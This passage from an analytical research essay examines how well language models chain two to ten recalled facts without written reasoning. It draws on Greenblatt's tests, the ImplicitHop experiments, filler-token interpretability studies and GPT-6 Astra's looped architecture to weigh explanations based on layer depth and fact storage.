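
Hops differ in difficulty, but the formula assumes that they are all equally hard. When Greenblatt tried two-hop questions about facts that he thought were better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because it is good at recalling facts about award winners, who did not appear in the easier set. So even with the number of hops and layers fixed, p depends heavily on which facts the chain contains.

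The choice of facts matters for four-hop questions because Greenblatt built long questions by feeding the number from one question into another, and few of his hops turn a person or a state back into a usable number. All the four-hop examples he lists include, in the middle of the chain, either the number of counties in a state or the day of the month on which an award winner was born. These facts are obscure, and many two-hop questions need neither. The extra link would have to succeed about one time in seven to bring Gemini from 34% down to about 5%. That rate is low, but Opus 4's results show that the choice of facts can have a large effect on accuracy. A fairer test would compare three-hop and four-hop questions made from the same kinds of links.

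The assumption that each hop succeeds independently is also doubtful. If a model could chain some kinds of fact reliably and others hardly ever, success on one hop would be correlated with success on the next, and accuracy would fall more slowly than the formula predicts. The drop at four hops would then be harder to explain without some limit.

Finally, the formula ignores guessing, which probably accounts for most of GPT-4's 3.9% at three hops.

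### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

Greenblatt also tested sums of two recalled facts, which a model can look up in the same layers. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times.

He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two such facts. This adds one lookup in the periodic table, which these models know very well. Gemini's accuracy fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5's to 7.3%. The model must now take three steps in order, recalling the two numbers, adding them, and finding the element. Gemini's score is close to the 34% it reached on three-hop chains.

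The number of sequential steps therefore seems to matter much more than the number of facts, though sums of many facts are also hard. Greenblatt had expected models to do far better on long sums than on chains of the same length, but the advantage was smaller.

### Six hops through Wikidata

ImplicitHop uses chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" for two hops. Detkov and colleagues drew the chains at random from 30 relations between popular entities, with 200 chains for each length. They removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities or an earlier entity's name contained a later entity. A model's score counts only chains for which it could answer each individual hop.

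DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of questions about facts recalled from memory at two hops, at most 12% at four and 2–6% at six. The formula, which assumes independent hops, predicts about 41% at three hops, 26% at four and 11% at six for a model with 64% at two. The strongest model scored less than half the predicted accuracy at four hops. For a model with 37% at two hops, the formula predicts 5% at four, so its low score there needs no further explanation.

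The rule that a model must know every fact makes a steep drop less likely. A six-hop chain is kept only if the model knows all six facts, so the remaining long chains should tend to involve famous people and places. Shortcuts can make the drop look steeper. The filter checks links in Wikidata, not the texts that a model has read, and a film's article may well mention when its director was born. If such links raised the two-hop scores, they also raised the predictions for longer chains, and part of the extra drop at four hops is an artefact. Yang and colleagues searched training texts for pairs of entities in their two-hop questions, but Detkov and colleagues did no such search.

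Both data sets still differ sharply from MQuAKE, on which Llama 3 8B was as accurate at four hops as at three. Both were built with some effort to exclude shortcuts, and accuracy on them is close to the floor at four hops.

### The same layers with the facts in the prompt

Detkov and colleagues also tested models with the facts in the prompt. They gave every entity an invented name so that models could not answer from memory, and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations so that models had to follow the right chain from its start. The table shows the scores for recall from memory, for this prompt, and for a third condition in which the prompt gave the facts under their real names.

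| Hops | Facts in memory | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts in the prompt, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% | – |
| 3 | – | at least 94% | – |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% (Kimi) | – |
| 5 | at most 12% | 58% (Kimi) | – |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% | 36–71% |

Greenblatt found the same contrast in one model. He gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel laureates in physics, so it only had to match strings. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions without error and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which scored 31% at two hops and 7% at three.

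A model has the same layers wherever the facts are, so these models have enough layers for three lookups in sequence. The version of the late-resolution hypothesis in which three steps are too many is therefore wrong.

The layer-count version could still hold if recalling a fact from the weights takes more layers per hop than looking it up in the prompt. This is plausible, because a lookup in the prompt can take a single attention step, while Geva and colleagues found that recalling one fact needs MLP layers to enrich the subject before attention can extract the attribute. Kimi still answers more than half of the questions correctly at five hops from the prompt, while no model gets much more than half right at two hops from memory. These scores suggest that each recalled hop would have to use about two and a half times as many layers, which is not an unreasonable number.

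Facts in the prompt may also let a model follow a chain in fewer layers, because pointer doubling can give it a head start that is not available for facts stored in the weights. Success on three hops in the prompt is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what three recalled hops would require.

The storage version needs no extra assumption here, because attention can read the prompt at any layer, whereas a fact in the weights is available only at the layers where training put it. A representation mismatch is also consistent with this, since looking up a fact by matching names in the prompt may not need the bridge entity in the form that recall requires.

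### The cliff in the prompt scores

The prompt results also contain the clearest sign of a depth limit in either study. Kimi's accuracy was 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. If each hop succeeded independently, it would still be about 97% at six. Instead, the chance of getting one more hop right fell from 82% to 72% and then to 50%. DeepSeek fell to chance at five hops and Nemotron at six, where chance is the roughly 6% accuracy of picking one of the 17 chains at random.

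Near-perfect scores followed by a steep fall are what one would expect from a model with enough layers for short chains but too few for long ones. The storage version doesn't predict this pattern, because every fact is in the prompt. The fall could also come from training on too few long chains. Longer chains make the prompt harder too, since 17 chains of six links contain twice as many facts as 17 chains of three. But for this to explain the fall, each further link would have to become much harder to find, and doubling the number of facts seems a small change to have that effect.

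The last column of the table is harder to interpret. With the real names, models could use both the prompt and memory, and accuracy at six hops reached 36–71%, compared with 4–29% for the prompt alone and 2–6% for memory alone. Perhaps a hop that fails using one source can succeed using the other. Familiar names may also be easier to process than invented ones, and a model that recognises the entities can rule out absurd answers.

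### More tokens and no more layers

Filler tokens allow a second test because they add token positions but no layers, so the longest sequence of steps that depend on one another stays the same however many are added.

Filler nevertheless raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% at two hops and from 18% to 34% at three. Gemini must therefore have enough layers to answer the three-hop questions that it gets right only with filler. The gain at three hops is also about as large as the formula predicts from the gain at two. Filler seems to make each hop more reliable, and there is no sign that it removes a special barrier at the third.

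Repeating the question raises accuracy about as much as adding filler. In a second copy, every token can attend to the whole question, which is roughly the advantage encoders have in the theorems by Chen, Peng and Wu. Greenblatt found that two-hop accuracy rose smoothly with the number of repeats and the amount of filler. Five repeats worked best for Anthropic's models on his questions about sums.

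Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out what they do with filler. The gains varied a good deal by task:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
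| Name the last letter of a state's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Rows of dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped about equally on the first task, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. Qwen 3 480B benefited little from filler, gaining only four points on the last-letter task and none on sums.

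Without filler, the last position in DeepSeek V3 gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question at layer 40. With filler, this share fell to 3–4%, and the position attended instead to the filler tokens, which had themselves attended to the question. The logit lens showed the first recalled number at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gave a wrong answer, the lens usually showed both numbers but not their sum, which means the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

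The equations are the closest of these tasks to a chain of hops, because each value depends on the previous one. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in sequence from lower to higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the dots. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model performs its ordinary single pass at more positions, and that this is much less like written reasoning. This agrees with the layer calculation above. Filler gives the model room to repeat the same sequence several times, and one correct attempt may be enough.

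To check that the answer depends on the filler, they took the vectors that attention reads from one question's filler positions and put them into the model's run on a second question. For a sum with one recalled fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates and became the output in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th and became the output in 6.4% of cases. The filler positions therefore affect the answer, but much of the computation also takes other routes.

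The filler results bear on the late-resolution hypothesis by favouring the suggestion by Biran and colleagues that a chain can fail because of timing. If attention moves a bridge entity to the last position too early or too weakly, extra positions give the model more chances to retrieve it. The results also show that scores without filler understate what the layers can do, so the limit in the layer-count version cannot be inferred directly from such scores.

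### What size buys

Scores at two and three hops rose a great deal from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear how much of this rise came from size, because the developers do not publish these models' parameter or layer counts. Newer models are also not always better, as Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, on Greenblatt's chains. In the early measurements on LLaMA 2, performance on the second hop did not improve with size.

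Open models allow a more direct comparison, and Detkov and colleagues tested 15 of them, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on a second task. Each prompt listed the edges of a random graph, a set of 50 to 60 points with links between them, and asked about the points exactly k links away from a starting point. The authors report results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron in detail:

| Task | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
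|---|---|---|---|
| Name a point at this distance | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| Say whether a given point is at this distance | 93–100% | – | 49–56% |
| Count the points at this distance | 43–69% | at most 16% | at most 16% |
| List all the points at this distance | 71–100% | at most 12% | at most 12% |

The other 12 models, from smallest to largest, followed the same pattern. Some of these scores are no better than chance. With an average of three links per point, about one point in seven lies two hops from the start and just under a quarter lie three hops away, so random guessing would match the scores for naming one point three hops away.

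The graph task measures more than the length of a chain, so the collapse in accuracy at two hops doesn't mean that large models cannot chain two facts in a prompt. The same three families followed two hops from the prompt without error in the Wikidata chains, where each lookup has one answer. In a graph, a point has several neighbours, a link runs in both directions, and a point counts as two hops away only if no shorter route exists. The model therefore has to keep track of a set of points and rule out the closer ones.

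Small models may fail even at questions that need only one link between facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. In its test, three sentences give the birth years of three people, three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would give 33.3%, and no model reliably did better. This held for transformers and for models that pass information between tokens in other ways. Changing the wording, answer format or subject made no difference.

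A lack of layers can hardly be the reason, because Llama 3 8B, which is the same size, has 32 layers and this question takes two lookups in a text of seven sentences. *Physics of Language Models* concludes that ordinary pretraining only begins to develop two-hop reasoning at this scale. The much larger models in ImplicitHop got 100% on two hops in the prompt, so they must have acquired the skill from more parameters, more text or post-training. More layers may have helped, but the small models already had enough.

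### GPT-6 Astra and chains of ten

The best scores so far come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run on 7 September in which Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions of an "N-hop lookup" benchmark, with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 63%. The benchmark's name suggests that the model looks up the links in a list in the prompt. If so, Astra can follow ten links in a prompt, while the open models in ImplicitHop could not follow six, though that test included decoys under invented names.

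Astra was instructed to reply from immediate recall and GPT-5.5 was not, which may account for part of the gain. Astra also ran on the "low" reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 had reasoning switched off, but the system reported no reasoning tokens in any of Astra's runs.

An informal test of 24 handwritten questions gives some idea of whether Astra can chain facts from memory, which a lookup benchmark doesn't show. In one series, the model has to identify an airport named after an inventor, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Successive questions each add one link that makes the airport harder to identify. The series compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

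| The question starts from | Steps in sequence | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The birth city of Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would answer others of the same length. Counting letters also isn't factual recall in the usual sense. But the questions are new, and the link between Ulm and the answer is unlikely to appear in any text. Sol's accuracy fell to zero at four steps, where Astra was right more than two-thirds of the time.

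These scores are a problem for the simplest layer-count version, in which each hop takes the same number of layers. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so Astra should chain at most about twice as many facts. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, so it was reliable only at one hop, and Astra should be reliable up to about two. But Astra was right more than half of the time at five hops. The two sets of questions are different, and GPT-4 would do better on easier facts, but a gap this large must mostly come from Astra needing fewer layers for each hop or from some change other than depth.

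Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI made one such change, using looped transformers for part of Astra's architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four loops, based on OpenAI's statement on depth. Under the storage version, looping could help so much at almost unchanged depth because each loop makes every stored fact available again.

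The comparison does not show how much of Astra's lead over Sol comes from its loops, because the two models also differ in training, and more practice at combining facts could produce the same gain. There is also some evidence that a modest increase in depth helps a lot. The same essay cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's no-CoT time horizon. This horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written steps. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, and Astra's is probably 15 to 40. At that rate, the increase would require about two to two and a half times as many layers. However, the estimate from open models had several confounders, and the essay expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. Running Astra with one loop fewer on Greenblatt's three-hop and four-hop questions would show how much of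 its lead comes from the loops.
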